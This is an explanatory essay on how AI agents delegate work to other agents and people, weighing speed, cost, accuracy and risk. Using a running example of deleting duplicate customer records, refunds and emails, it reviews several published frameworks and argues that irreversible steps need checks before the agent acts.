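# How AI agents should delegate tasks: trading off speed, cost, accuracy and risk, and the role of reversibility

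## What delegation involves and what a delegator trades off

Delegation means handing a task from one party to another. AI agents are programs, mostly built around a large language model, that carry out multi-step jobs using tools such as databases, payment systems and email. An agent often does only part of a job and passes the rest to another agent or to a person. Someone then has to decide who gets the work, what the recipient may do, who checks the result and who bears the loss if it goes wrong. These decisions involve trade-offs among speed, cost, accuracy and risk, and a mistake in them matters more when nobody can undo the step.

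A delegator hands over a task, and a delegatee accepts it. Either can be a human or an AI. Suppose a company asks its support agent to find and delete duplicate customer records, refund 50 dollars each to 200 overcharged customers, and email those customers. Here a human delegates to an AI. The support agent may then delegate the matching of records to a specialized AI agent. This makes the support agent an orchestrator (an agent that splits a job, assigns the parts and combines the results) and the matching agent its sub-agent. If the matching agent passes some of the records to a third agent, the hand-offs form a delegation chain. An AI can also delegate to a human. For example, the support agent may ask a clerk to decide whether two records under one name belong to a single customer or to a father and son.

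### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation starts with splitting a job into parts but also assigns authority and responsibility, and so makes somebody accountable for the outcome. Authority is the power to act and decide. For the refunds, it is permission to issue them through the payment system, perhaps with a limit of 50 dollars per customer. Responsibility is the duty to do the task or bring about its result. Accountability is the duty to answer for how the task went.

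Nursing needs clear definitions of responsibility and accountability because nurses delegate tasks to assistants all day and mistakes harm patients. The *Joint Statement on Delegation* from the American Nurses Association and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) defines accountability as being answerable for one's own choices, decisions and actions as measured against a standard. Under NCSBN's *Delegation Guidelines*, the delegatee is responsible for the delegated activity, while the delegating nurse keeps overall accountability for the patient. Nurses can delegate only what is within their own scope of practice, and they can never delegate nursing judgement.

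So it is a little misleading to picture all three moving with the work. *A Logic of Delegation* (Norman and Reed, 2009) makes this point formally. Write S(x, A) for "agent x is responsible for bringing about the state of affairs A", and T(x, α) for "agent x is responsible for the execution of action α". Delegation is then S(x, T(y, α)), which means that x is responsible for y's being responsible for α. This formula implies both T(y, α) and T(x, α), so the delegatee becomes responsible for α and the delegator remains responsible for it. The second inference relies on an axiom from the logician Brian Chellas, which restates an old legal maxim that whoever acts through another has acted himself. In the rival account of Belnap and Perloff, "x is responsible for y's being responsible" is false whenever x and y are different agents. Chellas's axiom seems the better guide for a company whose agent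 has just deleted a customer's only record.

Accountability is especially difficult when the delegatee is a machine. Bara (2026) argues that no organisation or court can meaningfully hold an AI system accountable. His *Human–AI Integration Framework* (HAIF), a set of working rules for teams of people and AI systems, therefore requires every AI output to have a named human owner before it enters a delivery pipeline, crosses a team boundary or informs a decision. The owner need not read every output, but must answer for each one. HAIF deliberately excludes chains in which one agent delegates to another, because Bara thinks they remove the accountability that the rule is meant to secure.

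How much authority a delegator transfers depends on how closely it specifies the task. The theory goes back to Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), who wanted to base the notion of an agent's autonomy on kinds and levels of delegation. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi write that A delegates to B when A includes an action of B's in its own plan. In weak delegation, B need not know about this, and A simply counts on something that B will do anyway. Strict delegation needs an agreement, with B committed to A and both aware of the commitment. Castelfranchi's *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* contrasts this broad notion of delegation with an "institutional" one, in which the delegator also empowers the delegatee and passes on resources and duties. A support agent with access to a payment system needs the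 institutional kind.

Falcone and Castelfranchi also separate closed delegation, which specifies the actions completely, from open delegation, which may specify only a result. "Delete the records on this list" is a closed instruction, while "Make sure no customer has two records" is an open one. They regard some openness as unavoidable because the delegator often lacks the local and current knowledge that the task needs, but the more an agent solves problems for itself, the more likely its solution is to differ from what the delegator expected. An agent given the open instruction could merge, archive or delete the duplicates, so a delegator who leaves the method open also lets the agent choose whether the change can be undone.

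When A delegates a task to B, A can check the work itself, assign the check to B or another agent, or leave the work unchecked. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that the delegator may make this choice explicitly or leave it implicit in the parties' roles, so a delegator can drop the check without deciding to.

### Choosing among candidates

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes an early procedure for matching tasks to delegatees in a network of processors, none of which has enough information to solve the whole problem alone. A processor with a task to delegate broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should include and a deadline. Idle processors rank the announcements they have received and bid on one that suits them. The announcer ranks the bids, awards the contract and becomes the manager, responsible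 for monitoring the work and processing the results. The winner becomes the contractor, responsible for carrying out the task. A contractor may also split its task and award the parts to others, becoming their manager.

Smith saw that "most suitable" depends on who is judging. In his simulated network for tracking vehicles, the managers wanted sensors spread widely over the area, while the sensors wanted the nearest manager. He also warned in a footnote that a numerical priority would not generally be enough to rank tasks, because using one means assuming that everyone agrees on what is important and that importance can be measured on a single dimension.

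A delegator with several bids has the same problem. For example, the support agent might want someone to draft the 200 emails. The figures below are illustrative.

| Candidate | Time | Cost | Accuracy | Wrong drafts in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 minute | 0.10 dollars | 90% | 20 |
| Large model | 5 minutes | 2 dollars | 97% | 6 |
| Clerk | 60 minutes | 40 dollars | 99% | 2 |

An option is Pareto-optimal when no other option is at least as good on every measure and better on one. All three candidates in the table qualify, because each gain in accuracy takes more time and money. A fourth candidate offering 95% accuracy in 6 minutes for 3 dollars would be worse than the large model on every measure, so the delegator could drop it without deciding which measures matter most. To choose among the original three, the delegator needs a further rule.

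Whatever that rule is, it implies a value for avoiding a mistake. Moving from the small model to the large one costs 1.90 dollars and avoids 14 wrong drafts, or about 14 cents each. Moving from the large model to the clerk costs another 38 dollars and avoids four more, or 9.50 dollars each, and it adds 55 minutes of waiting. Someone who picks the clerk on these figures implicitly values avoiding a wrong email at that much or more.

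Griffiths (2005), in *Task Delegation using Experience-Based Multi-Dimensional Trust*, proposed one such rule well before language-model agents existed. His delegator keeps four trust scores for each possible partner, from 0 to 1: the likelihood that it will succeed, keep to the expected cost, finish on time and deliver the expected quality. Each score rises when a job meets expectations on that measure and falls when it does not. The delegator combines the scores with the partner's advertised price and quality in a weighted product,

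PV = f₁^μ₁ × f₂^μ₂ × … × fₙ^μₙ,

where each f is a factor, scaled so that higher is better, each μ is the weight the delegator gives it, and the weights add up to 1. The partner with the highest performance value, PV, gets the task.

Griffiths gives an example of choosing between two partners, neither of which is better on every measure. Alpha is cheaper and has a success score of 0.93. Beta's success score is only 0.42, but it is more dependable at delivering the price and quality it promised. With roughly equal weights and a slight emphasis on success, alpha wins by 6.741 to 5.411. When Griffiths cuts the weight on success from 0.2 to 0.05 and shifts the emphasis to cost and quality, beta wins by 6.116 to 5.965, although neither partner has changed. The formula makes the delegator's priorities explicit and applies them consistently, but it does not determine what they should be.

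Griffiths's simulations show that choosing a partner on one measure alone is a bad idea. With 30 agents and 500 tasks each, in a population that mixed reliable and unreliable partners, choosing by price alone gave the lowest cost per successful task but a failure figure of 3,902. Choosing by advertised quality gave a failure figure of 1,313. Both figures were worse than the one for choosing at random. The result partly reflects Griffiths's setup, in which unreliable agents tended to overstate their quality, but that is a plausible assumption about a market.

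Griffiths suggests that a delegator might weight success heavily for crucial goals, and prefer the cheapest partner for less important goals or when there is still time to give the task to somebody else. Having time to reassign the task is enough for drafting emails, since a bad draft is easy to throw away, but it doesn't help with a deletion if the botched attempt has already destroyed the data.

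### What anyone can undo

The support agent's job includes reversible, compensable and irreversible actions. An action is reversible when someone with the authority to do so can fully restore the prior state. It is compensable when nobody can fully undo it but someone can offset its effects. It is irreversible when neither can be done acceptably.

| Step | Remedy if the agent gets it wrong | Class |
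|---|---|---|
| Find duplicates | Discard the list | Reversible |
| Delete records, with a usable backup | Restore the records | Reversible |
| Delete records, without a backup | None | Irreversible |
| Refund 50 dollars | Charge the customer again or adjust the next bill | Compensable |
| Send the email | None that takes the message back | Irreversible |

The deletion appears in two rows because the same command can fall into different classes, depending on whether a backup exists, whether it is recent enough to contain the records, and whether someone has the right to restore from it. A backup that the company keeps for 30 days makes the deletion reversible for 30 days. If the agent's permissions extend to the backup, a bad enough mistake could delete the backup along with the records.

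The email is a less clean case than the table suggests. If the message merely gives the wrong amount, a correction will probably offset the harm, and the step looks compensable. If it shows one customer another customer's account details, a correction does nothing. The agent cannot know beforehand which error it is going to make, so it seems right to class the step by the error that nobody could repair. (Errors also travel. A false match on the list of duplicates is harmless while it is only a list, and becomes the loss of a real customer's record once the agent deletes from it.)

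### Taking back the task

"Reversible" can also mean that the delegation itself can be undone. One of Bara's four principles in HAIF is that delegation must be a governed and reversible act, meaning that a team can give the work back to a human "without friction or stigma". He worries that organisations under pressure to produce will keep increasing delegation and never reduce it. HAIF therefore makes an AI system's autonomy slower to raise than to lower. A system moves up through four levels of autonomy only after a minimum number of work cycles with acceptable error rates. Bara recommends three cycles for the first promotion, five for the next and eight for the last. The system moves down at once after a critical error, and any team member can trigger the demotion without formal approval. Bara calls these numbers reasoned estimates and leaves field tests to future work.

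This kind of reversibility applies to the assignment and doesn't guarantee that its effects can be undone. If the company withdraws the job after the agent has paid 120 of the 200 refunds, the other 80 won't go out, but the 120 stay paid. A team could follow HAIF's demotion rule perfectly and still lose every record the agent deleted before anyone noticed. Effects can also be reversible when the assignment isn't. For example, labels that an outside contractor's agent puts on suspected duplicates are easy to remove, even if the contract doesn't let the company take the work back until the end of the year.

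Work delegated to an AI agent can be taken back only if somebody is still able to do it. In the scenario Bara invented to illustrate HAIF, a developer admits to not having written a unit test from scratch in three months, and the team responds by scheduling a cycle of testing without AI.

Criticality is how severe the consequences are if the task fails, and it is distinct from both senses of reversibility. Sending an email with a misspelt greeting is irreversible but trivial. Deleting the entire customer database is critical even with a perfect backup, because support stops until someone restores it, and those hours are lost. Tomašev and colleagues list criticality and reversibility as separate characteristics of a task. Bara combines them in one scale, "consequence of error". Its lowest level covers internal, correctable errors, above that are external errors of moderate cost, and at the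 top is legal, financial, safety or reputational damage. If an agent deletes a stale duplicate without a backup, the error fits none of these levels well, because it is internal but can't be corrected, and it may not matter at all.

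## The view that the task's characteristics should set the controls

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a task by eleven characteristics, including criticality and reversibility. They think a delegator should look at these characteristics before choosing a delegatee, because they determine which delegatees are acceptable and how closely to watch them. The last column below applies the list to the support agent's job.

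| Characteristic | What it measures | In the customer-records job |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | How many steps the task has and how much reasoning they need | Matching records is harder than deleting them |
| Criticality | How severe the consequences of failure are | Losing a live customer's record is worse than sending a clumsy email |
| Uncertainty | How unclear the inputs or the chances of success are | Two records under one name may be a father and son |
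| Duration | How long the task takes | Minutes for an agent, days if a clerk reviews doubtful pairs |
| Cost | Money and computation | Model fees and the clerk's wages |
| Resource requirements | Tools, data access and skills | Access to the database and the payment system |
| Constraints | Legal, ethical and operational limits | Privacy law and the 50-dollar refund limit |
| Verifiability | How easily and cheaply someone can check the result | One lookup confirms that a refund went out |
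| Reversibility | How far anyone can undo the effects | Depends on the backup |
| Contextuality | How much outside information the task needs, and how sensitive it is | The emails draw on billing histories |
| Subjectivity | How far success is a matter of preference | Whether an apology sounds sincere |

Some of these characteristics directly imply a control. If a task's result is easy to check conclusively, the delegator can give the task to an agent it doesn't know, since the check will catch bad work. If the result is hard to check, the delegator needs either an agent it already trusts or a lot of expensive supervision. A task that needs little context can go to a less trusted agent because there is less information to leak.

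Tomašev and colleagues claim that irreversible tasks with effects in the real world need "stricter liability firebreaks and steeper authority gradients" than reversible ones. A liability firebreak is a point in a delegation chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human for new authority. An authority gradient is the difference in authority between the party that gives an instruction and the party that carries it out. Their examples of irreversible tasks are executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an external email, and their examples of reversible ones are drafting an email and flagging a database entry.

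### From splitting the job to closing it

Tomašev and colleagues object that current delegation methods rely on fixed rules of thumb, which would probably fail in an open market of agents. They make five demands of a better method:

- *Dynamic assessment:* the delegator keeps checking a delegatee's current state, including its workload and remaining budget, and doesn't rely on reputation alone.
- *Adaptive execution:* the delegator can switch delegatees in the middle of a task.
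- *Structural transparency:* someone can audit both the process and the outcome, and so tell incompetence from malice.
- *Scalable market coordination:* the method works among very large numbers of agents and people who don't know each other.
- *Systemic resilience:* one failure doesn't spread through the network, which is a particular danger when many agents run on the same few models.

The process starts with splitting the job under a rule called contract-first decomposition, which allows a delegator to hand over a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part can be verified with an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. *DelegateEval* (2026), an evaluation of platforms for personal service agents, adopts the same rule and concludes that whoever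 splits the work must decide in advance how to show that it is complete.

"Tidy up our customer list" fails this test, but "List every pair of records with the same email address and date of birth" passes because a short program can check the result. Splitting a task doesn't always produce testable parts, though. Dividing an apology into sentences, for example, doesn't make its sincerity testable. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people will disagree about subjective work even with a detailed rubric, and rely on dispute resolution in those cases.

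The next step is to assign the task. They doubt that central registries of agents would scale, and prefer market hubs where delegators advertise tasks and both agents and humans bid, much as in Smith's Contract Net. They sketch a machine-readable bid, called a bid object, in which an agent offers to do a job within 300 seconds for 5 dollars in a digital currency, with a bond of 0.50 dollars. The bid also includes the agent's identity, a privacy guarantee and an expiry time. The winning bid becomes a contract with performance requirements, a method of verification, automatic penalties, and compensation for the delegatee if the delegator cancels.

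The bond in this example is a tenth of the price. That might discourage a bidder from taking work it can't do, but it would do little to compensate a company whose database the bidder had wiped. The example only illustrates the format, and a delegator could ask for a larger bond. But the format has no field for the damage a bidder could do, so the delegator would have to work that out separately.

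The delegator chooses among bids by looking for a Pareto-optimal option across cost, speed, quality, privacy and uncertainty. It repeats the comparison as the work proceeds, and it must account for the overhead of switching before it moves the job to a bidder that now looks better.

All this negotiation, contracting and checking adds overhead that could exceed a task's value, so Tomašev and colleagues propose a complexity floor, below which a delegator skips the procedure and has the task done directly. For example, suppose a large model drafts 200 emails for 2 dollars, or one cent each. If a separate contract for each draft cost five cents to negotiate and verify, delegation would cost six times as much as the drafting alone. The floor exempts tasks with low criticality, high certainty and short duration. It seems to me an oversight to leave out reversibility, because an irreversible mistake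 such as emailing the wrong customer can take only a second, and an agent that has confused two customers may be quite certain it has the right one.

A delegator can monitor a task by checking only the final result or by following intermediate steps and resource use. The second approach takes more work but suits long or critical tasks. When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A often can't observe C. B then monitors C and sends A a signed report, so A is monitoring B's ability to monitor C.

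Problems can come from outside the task, such as a data service going down, or from inside it, such as a delegatee that stops responding, overspends or fails a check. The delegator diagnoses the cause and chooses a response, from adjusting a setting to decomposing the whole task again. A contract can name a backup agent in advance, and saved checkpoints let the replacement resume from partial work. Tomašev and colleagues also want waiting periods or rising fees for frequent re-delegation, because a task might otherwise be passed back and forth between two barely qualified agents.

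The task closes once its completion is verified. The delegator can inspect the result itself, hire an auditor, ask for a cryptographic proof that a particular program ran correctly, or have several agents judge the result and reward those in the majority. The payment sits in escrow alongside a stake from the delegatee. The contract treats the work as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond. A panel settles disputes that software can't. An error found after the challenge period still lowers the delegatee's reputation.

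### Where reversibility changes the controls

Reversibility enters this process at several points, with a different condition attached at almost every one.

| Point in the process | Condition | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the task | Irreversible, with effects in the real world | Stricter firebreaks and steeper gradients |
| Granting permissions | Low criticality and high reversibility | The agent can hold standing permissions |
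| Responding to a failure | Reversible | The delegator may re-delegate automatically |
| Responding to a failure | Irreversible and highly critical | The delegator must terminate the task or escalate to a human |
| Just before acting | Irreversible or high-consequence | The agent must ask for explicit confirmation |
| Concluding recommendation | High criticality and low reversibility | The task may need structured permissions and tiered approvals |

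Reversibility matters most in the rule about failures. Tomašev and colleagues write that the choice of response is "ultimately governed by the task's reversibility". Urgency affects how fast the delegator must respond, but reversibility determines whether the delegator may try again without asking anyone.

The switch between "and" and "or" affects ordinary work. The confirmation rule covers even an email whose only possible fault is a misspelt greeting, so the support agent would ask for confirmation 200 times. The failure rule doesn't cover that email, because its strict half applies only to tasks that are also critical and its lenient half only to reversible ones. Elsewhere, Tomašev and colleagues want tasks of low criticality or low uncertainty to run without interruption, since overseers who get too many requests start approving them by habit. An agent sending the email can't follow both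 that advice and the confirmation rule.

Restoring a deleted database from a perfect backup is the opposite case, reversible but critical. If the restore fails, the task can be re-delegated automatically, even though each failed attempt keeps the support desk closed longer. For high-stakes fields such as healthcare, Tomašev and colleagues would grant access only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate. They base this on high criticality and contextuality and don't mention reversibility. I think the framework is best read as giving the heaviest controls to tasks that are both irreversible and critical, giving the lightest to tasks that are neither, and leaving the mixed cases to judgement.

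### Why the checks have to come first

Tomašev and colleagues don't argue at length for their claim about irreversible tasks, but the rest of their framework contains an argument for it. Most of its protections work after something has gone wrong. Monitoring finds the fault, re-delegation gives the job to someone better, a checkpoint saves the partial work, and the escrow withholds the payment. These protections depend on a second attempt still being able to achieve what the first was meant to. If the first attempt has permanently destroyed what the second would work on, trying again can't help, so any protection the delegator wants must be in place before the agent acts.

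Suppose a delegatee gets a task right 90% of the time, and the delegator notices every failure and can restore the starting point. If the attempts are independent, the chance that three in a row fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the first failure is permanent, the chance of a loss stays at one in ten. To bring it down to one in a thousand, a check before the action would have to stop 99 of every 100 bad attempts. (The comparison flatters retrying a little, because agents built on the same model are likely to repeat each other's mistakes.)

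The argument also exposes a gap in contract-first decomposition. Deleting a record is highly verifiable, since the record is either there or it isn't, so the task would easily pass the test for delegation. But the check comes after the deletion. Tomašev and colleagues describe verification as the event that turns a provisional output into a settled fact, and a deletion without a backup is final as soon as it happens. For an irreversible step, a delegator should ask whether someone can check it before it takes effect, which is a harder condition to meet than verifiability.

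Splitting the task can often meet that condition. One sub-agent flags the suspected duplicates, someone checks the flags, and another sub-agent deletes only the approved records. Flagging is the difficult part of the job, and because it is reversible, the framework's ordinary tools work for it. The only irreversible step left is deleting the approved records.

This reasoning supports prior checks more directly than it supports the two measures in the original claim. A firebreak determines who pays and a gradient determines who gives the orders, but a company could have both even if no one had looked at the list.

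### The customer records again

Suppose the support agent finds 500 pairs of possible duplicates. Under the framework, it would first split the job into parts that it can check. A program can confirm that the email address and date of birth match in 460 pairs. The other 40 need human judgement, so the agent sends them to the clerk. Preparing the refunds and drafting the emails become separate parts, with the refunds checked against the ledger.

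It would be wise to make checking the backup a separate task. The framework treats reversibility as a property of the task, but whether this deletion can be reversed depends on the backup, so somebody has to restore a few records into a test copy and check whether they are complete. This test takes little effort and can be verified, and its result determines which rules apply to the deletion.

The agent then invites bids for the matching. If the winner returns a list that fails the check, the agent can give the work to the next bidder without asking anyone, because the company has lost only a little time and money. For the deletion, suppose the agent sees from the record count that 53 records have gone after 50 deletions. If there is a working backup, it can restore the three extra records and delegate the task again. Otherwise it must stop and call a human, which protects the rest of the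 database but won't recover the three records.

Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as a matter of degree, but their failure rule covers only reversible tasks and irreversible, highly critical ones. The refunds are compensable, so they don't fit clearly into either category. One double refund costs the company 50 dollars and hardly needs a human. A fault that doubled all 200 would cost an extra 10,000 dollars and need 200 corrections, some involving customers who had closed their accounts. The delegator would have to decide for itself how many wrong refunds justify stopping.

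### What a delegator has to add

Tomašev and colleagues give no weights for the eleven characteristics, no formula for combining them and no scale for measuring reversibility. Two companies could follow the framework carefully and still choose different controls for a task that is critical but involves little uncertainty, or one that is irreversible but easy to check beforehand. The paper also reports no experiment, so it doesn't show whether an agent that considered all eleven characteristics would make fewer serious mistakes than one given a single instruction to ask before deleting anything.

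The paper's framework is conceptual, without an implementation or empirical validation, as Wang (2026) notes in *AESP*, a protocol for agents that spend their owners' money. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, wrongly calls the paper a "comprehensive empirical study of delegation patterns in LLM-based systems".

Wang's software implements parts of the framework for payments. It puts every payment request through eight fixed checks: a limit per transaction, permitted hours, approved recipients, approved blockchains, approved methods, a review of the first payment, a minimum balance and a budget. Requests that pass go ahead automatically, and the rest go to the owner for review. Important policy changes, such as raising a spending limit, require biometric confirmation. Wang hypothesizes that the checks will automatically block at least 90% of unauthorized transactions while blocking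 or escalating at most 5% of legitimate ones. None of the checks tests whether the payment can be reversed. That may not matter much for blockchain payments, which are generally hard to reverse once settled, but a company couldn't use the same checks to distinguish deleting a record from flagging it.

Sun tries to supply the missing weights by having a neural network learn them. The network looks at the situation and sets a weight λ between 0 and 1. A delegation policy then minimises

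λ × safety loss + (1 − λ) × efficiency loss,

where the safety loss is the expected share of unsafe decisions, and the efficiency loss is the cost of unfinished or poor work. The policy chooses a sub-agent and a degree of delegation, from 0, where the sub-agent only recommends, to 1, where it acts without review. It must also keep the probability of a safe decision at 1 − δ or higher, for a risk tolerance δ that the user picks.

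Sun wants λ to rise when the situation is risky, but the formula doesn't seem to produce that. Sun trains the network to minimise the same weighted sum whose weights it sets, so it can do best by putting all the weight on whichever loss the policy can push lower. According to Sun, minimising the safety loss pushes the policy towards never delegating autonomously. If that brings the safety loss to zero, setting λ to 1 everywhere gives a perfect score and removes the trade-off. The first version of Sun's paper contains a plan for experiments but no results, so it offers no evidence that training avoids this.

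Even with good weights, Sun's constraint would need care on irreversible tasks. Sun's example δ of 0.05 allows up to 5% of decisions to be unsafe. For 200 sent emails, that means up to ten unsafe ones that no one can recall. Reversibility affects the decision only if someone includes it in the definition of a safe decision, and Sun takes that definition as given.

### Two attempts at a scale

Other researchers have tried to provide the scale of reversibility that the framework lacks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the actions a financial agent can take into twelve classes, organized by reversibility. A bank would state which classes a particular agent may and may not use, and a tester could then check that statement against the agent's actual permissions.

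| Class | Action | Reversibility, according to Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Read or retrieve; analyse or compute | Not applicable |
| A3, A4 | Draft for a person; recommend or route | Fully reversible |
| A5 | Write to internal systems, such as tickets and customer records | Reversible |
| A6 | Commit internally, such as merging code or closing a case | Semi-reversible |
| A7 | Communicate with outsiders | Hard to reverse |
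| A8 | Make a bounded transaction, such as blocking a card | Partially reversible |
| A9 | Move funds | Irreversible |
| A10 | File with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 | Change access rights or infrastructure | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| A12 | Create sub-agents or give another agent credentials | Amplifying |

Hsu and colleagues put handing work to another agent in the last class, "amplifying", beyond moving money, whatever the work is. This class describes an increase in what the system can do, not a degree of reversibility. A company can easily undo the creation of a sub-agent by shutting it down, but the sub-agent adds to the system's capabilities while it runs. The support agent would therefore need A12 permission to hand over even the matching of records, which is harmless in itself.

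Hsu and colleagues also point out that a group of sub-agents can perform an action that none of them could perform alone. For example, one retrieves the account data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it. Someone who splits a job and sets controls for each part separately, as contract-first decomposition encourages, may miss this risk because each part can look harmless even though together they move money. They therefore want the profile to record the combined class and the testers to examine the whole system.

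The classes work less well for the deletion. Deleting a duplicate looks like an ordinary update to a customer record, which belongs to A5, a class the table lists as reversible. But a class describes a kind of action, so it stays the same whether or not the company has a backup. Hsu and colleagues partly address this with a separate profile entry for whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions without a heavy penalty. They leave the choice of controls to the bank and its regulators, so a high class doesn't by itself require any controls.

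Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, worries that a person's consent loses its meaning as one robot passes a task to another. Haklidir gives each action an irreversibility score, IR, from 0 to 1, and attaches a fixed consequence to the top of the scale. Actions below 0.3 are reversible, like moving a cup. Those from 0.3 up to 0.7 are partially reversible, like rearranging furniture. Those at 0.7 and above are irreversible, like throwing something away or making a surgical incision.

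The score feeds into a measure of how far the original consent has degraded,

Γ = α·IR + β·Δt + γ·D + λ·A,

where Δt is the time since the person consented, D is the length of the delegation chain and A is the ambiguity of what the person agreed to. All of them run from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. If Γ exceeds a threshold, the robot has to get consent again. In Haklidir's example a patient agrees to "daily care", and three hours later the third robot in the chain is about to give the patient oral medication. The medication has an IR of 0.6, while time, chain length and ambiguity score 0.375, 0.6 and 0.3. With a weight of 0.4 on irreversibility and 0.2 on each of the others,

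Γ = 0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495.

The threshold is 0.45, so the robot asks. Moving a pillow scores 0.215 and goes ahead.

Actions in the irreversible tier need fresh human consent, whatever Γ and the other scores are. Haklidir imagines a resident who tells a household robot to keep the house tidy. The robot delegates the kitchen to a second robot, which gets a third to throw out expired items. The system halts the disposal and asks the resident about the specific items, since few people would expect tidying to include throwing their things away.

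Haklidir's weights show why the exception matters. Suppose the first robot immediately passes a clear instruction to a second one, and the action has an IR of 0.8. The irreversibility term contributes 0.32, the chain length contributes 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, as in the pillow example, and the time and ambiguity terms are zero. Γ is therefore 0.40, which is below the threshold. The formula alone would let the second robot carry out an irreversible action because the other terms are low. Any weighted sum can do this unless the weight on irreversibility is large enough to cross the threshold alone, in which case the other terms hardly matter for irreversible actions.

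The exception makes a lot depend on the 0.7 cutoff, but Haklidir doesn't explain how to measure IR. The paper gives administered medication as an example of something nobody can recover, but later puts "non-critical medication" in the partially reversible tier. The word "non-critical" suggests that the score also reflects severity, though it was supposed to measure only whether someone can undo the action. Haklidir acknowledges that the notation is conceptual, that the weights and threshold need empirical calibration, and that frequent requests for consent would lead people to approve without thinking.

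## The view that delegation should follow measured cost and quality

The frameworks above require someone to decide how much weight to give each factor. Engineers who build agent systems prefer to run a strong model and a cheap one on the same work, compare their cost and quality, and give the cheap model whatever work it does well enough.

Delegation by measured cost and quality began with single requests. A router picks one model for each request, while a cascade tries a cheap model first and moves to a stronger one if the first answer looks doubtful. Arya and Jain (2026), in *Partial Routing*, argue that using one model for a whole long job wastes money, because most long jobs mix easy and difficult work. Using a strong model throughout means paying top prices for the routine steps, and a cheap model gets the difficult ones wrong. Their method therefore routes parts of a job.

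### How partial routing works

The strong model, called the lead, acts as orchestrator, and the cheap one, called the worker, is its sub-agent. Before the lead delegates anything, the method builds a profile of both models:

1. Each model does the same set of tasks alone. The system logs every step, its token cost and the final test results.
2. A language model reads the logs and labels each step with a recurring subtask, such as "backend logic" or "verification". It adds a new label only when it meets a new kind of work, and it merges duplicates at the end.
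3. A language-model judge scores both models' work on each subtask from 0 to 1, without knowing which model did which. The judge has instructions to ignore speed and token use.

The saving from delegating a subtask is

Saving = 1 − (worker's average cost ÷ lead's average cost).

The quality drop on a task is the lead's score minus the worker's. Write g for the average drop across tasks and m for the worst drop, counting either as zero if it is negative. Then

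Risk = (1 − ρ) × g + ρ × m.

Arya and Jain set ρ to 0.5, so the average and the worst case count equally. This penalises a worker that is usually fine but occasionally fails badly. The final score is

D = δ × Saving − (1 − δ) × Risk,

where the user picks δ between 0 and 1, and a higher δ gives more weight to saving money. If D is 0.15 or more, the policy is to delegate the subtask. If D is −0.15 or less, the lead keeps it. In between, the lead decides case by case. There are two exceptions. The lead always keeps coordination work such as planning, and it always decides case by case when the scores are too few or too erratic to trust.

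Here is an illustrative case. Suppose the strong model charges 1.00 dollar to match a batch of customer records and the cheap model charges 0.20 dollars, a saving of 0.8. The cheap model's average drop in quality is 0.05, but on one batch it confused several fathers and sons, for a drop of 0.5. The risk is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.275. With δ at 0.5,

D = 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.275 = 0.2625,

so the lead delegates the matching. With δ at 0.2,

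D = 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.275 = −0.06,

so the lead decides case by case. On these figures the policy is to delegate at any δ above about 0.40, and to keep the work with the lead only below about 0.12.

During a real job, the lead's prompt includes the list of subtasks and their outcomes. To delegate work, the lead writes a brief with the objective, relevant files, constraints and acceptance criteria. The worker starts with an empty context and returns a report, and the lead is prompted to verify the work itself rather than rely on the report. Neither model needs training. One profile cost about $30 to build, so a company could afford a new one whenever a provider updates a model.

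### What the experiments found

Arya and Jain tested the method on two benchmarks. In ViBench, an agent builds a web application from a written specification, and another agent tries it in a browser and scores it from 0 to 100. The lead was GLM 5.2 and the worker was MiniMax M3. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agent completes a command-line task and passes if the result satisfies a set of tests. The lead on this benchmark was GPT-6.1 Sol and the worker was GPT-6 Luna. The profiles came from five ViBench applications and 12 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the results below are for ten other applications and 23 other tasks. "Unguided" means that the lead could delegate but had no profile.

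| Method | ViBench score | Terminal-Bench passes | Dollars per ViBench application | Dollars per Terminal-Bench task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead alone | 70.2 | 54.3% | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Worker alone | 46.9 | 8.7% | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Lead alone, with the list of subtasks | 68.9 | 58.7% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Unguided delegation | 75.6 | 54.3% | 0.59 | 1.07 |
| Partial routing, δ = 0.10 | 65.4 | 54.3% | 0.60 | 0.98 |
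| Partial routing, δ = 0.40 | 72.9 | 54.3% | 0.66 | 1.08 |
| Partial routing, δ = 0.75 | 78.5 | 60.9% | 0.67 | 1.19 |

At δ = 0.75, partial routing had the best score on both benchmarks, and on ViBench it also cost 19% less than the lead alone. The Terminal-Bench gain was only three passes in 46 runs (28 against 25).

Measuring quality probably didn't produce these gains. Delegating saved at least about 60% on every subtask in the two profiles. At δ = 0.75, that saving adds at least 0.45 to D, and risk subtracts at most 0.25. So D would have been at least 0.20, enough to delegate, even if the worker had failed completely every time. Apart from the two exceptions, the policy at the winning setting was to delegate everything. At the lower settings, the quality scores affected what the lead kept, but on ViBench both of those settings scored worse and cost more than unguided delegation.

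Raising δ, which gives more weight to saving money, should make jobs cheaper, but costs rose with δ on both benchmarks. One likely reason is that the saving formula compares what each model spent when working alone, which leaves out the cost of writing briefs, reading reports and fixing what comes back.

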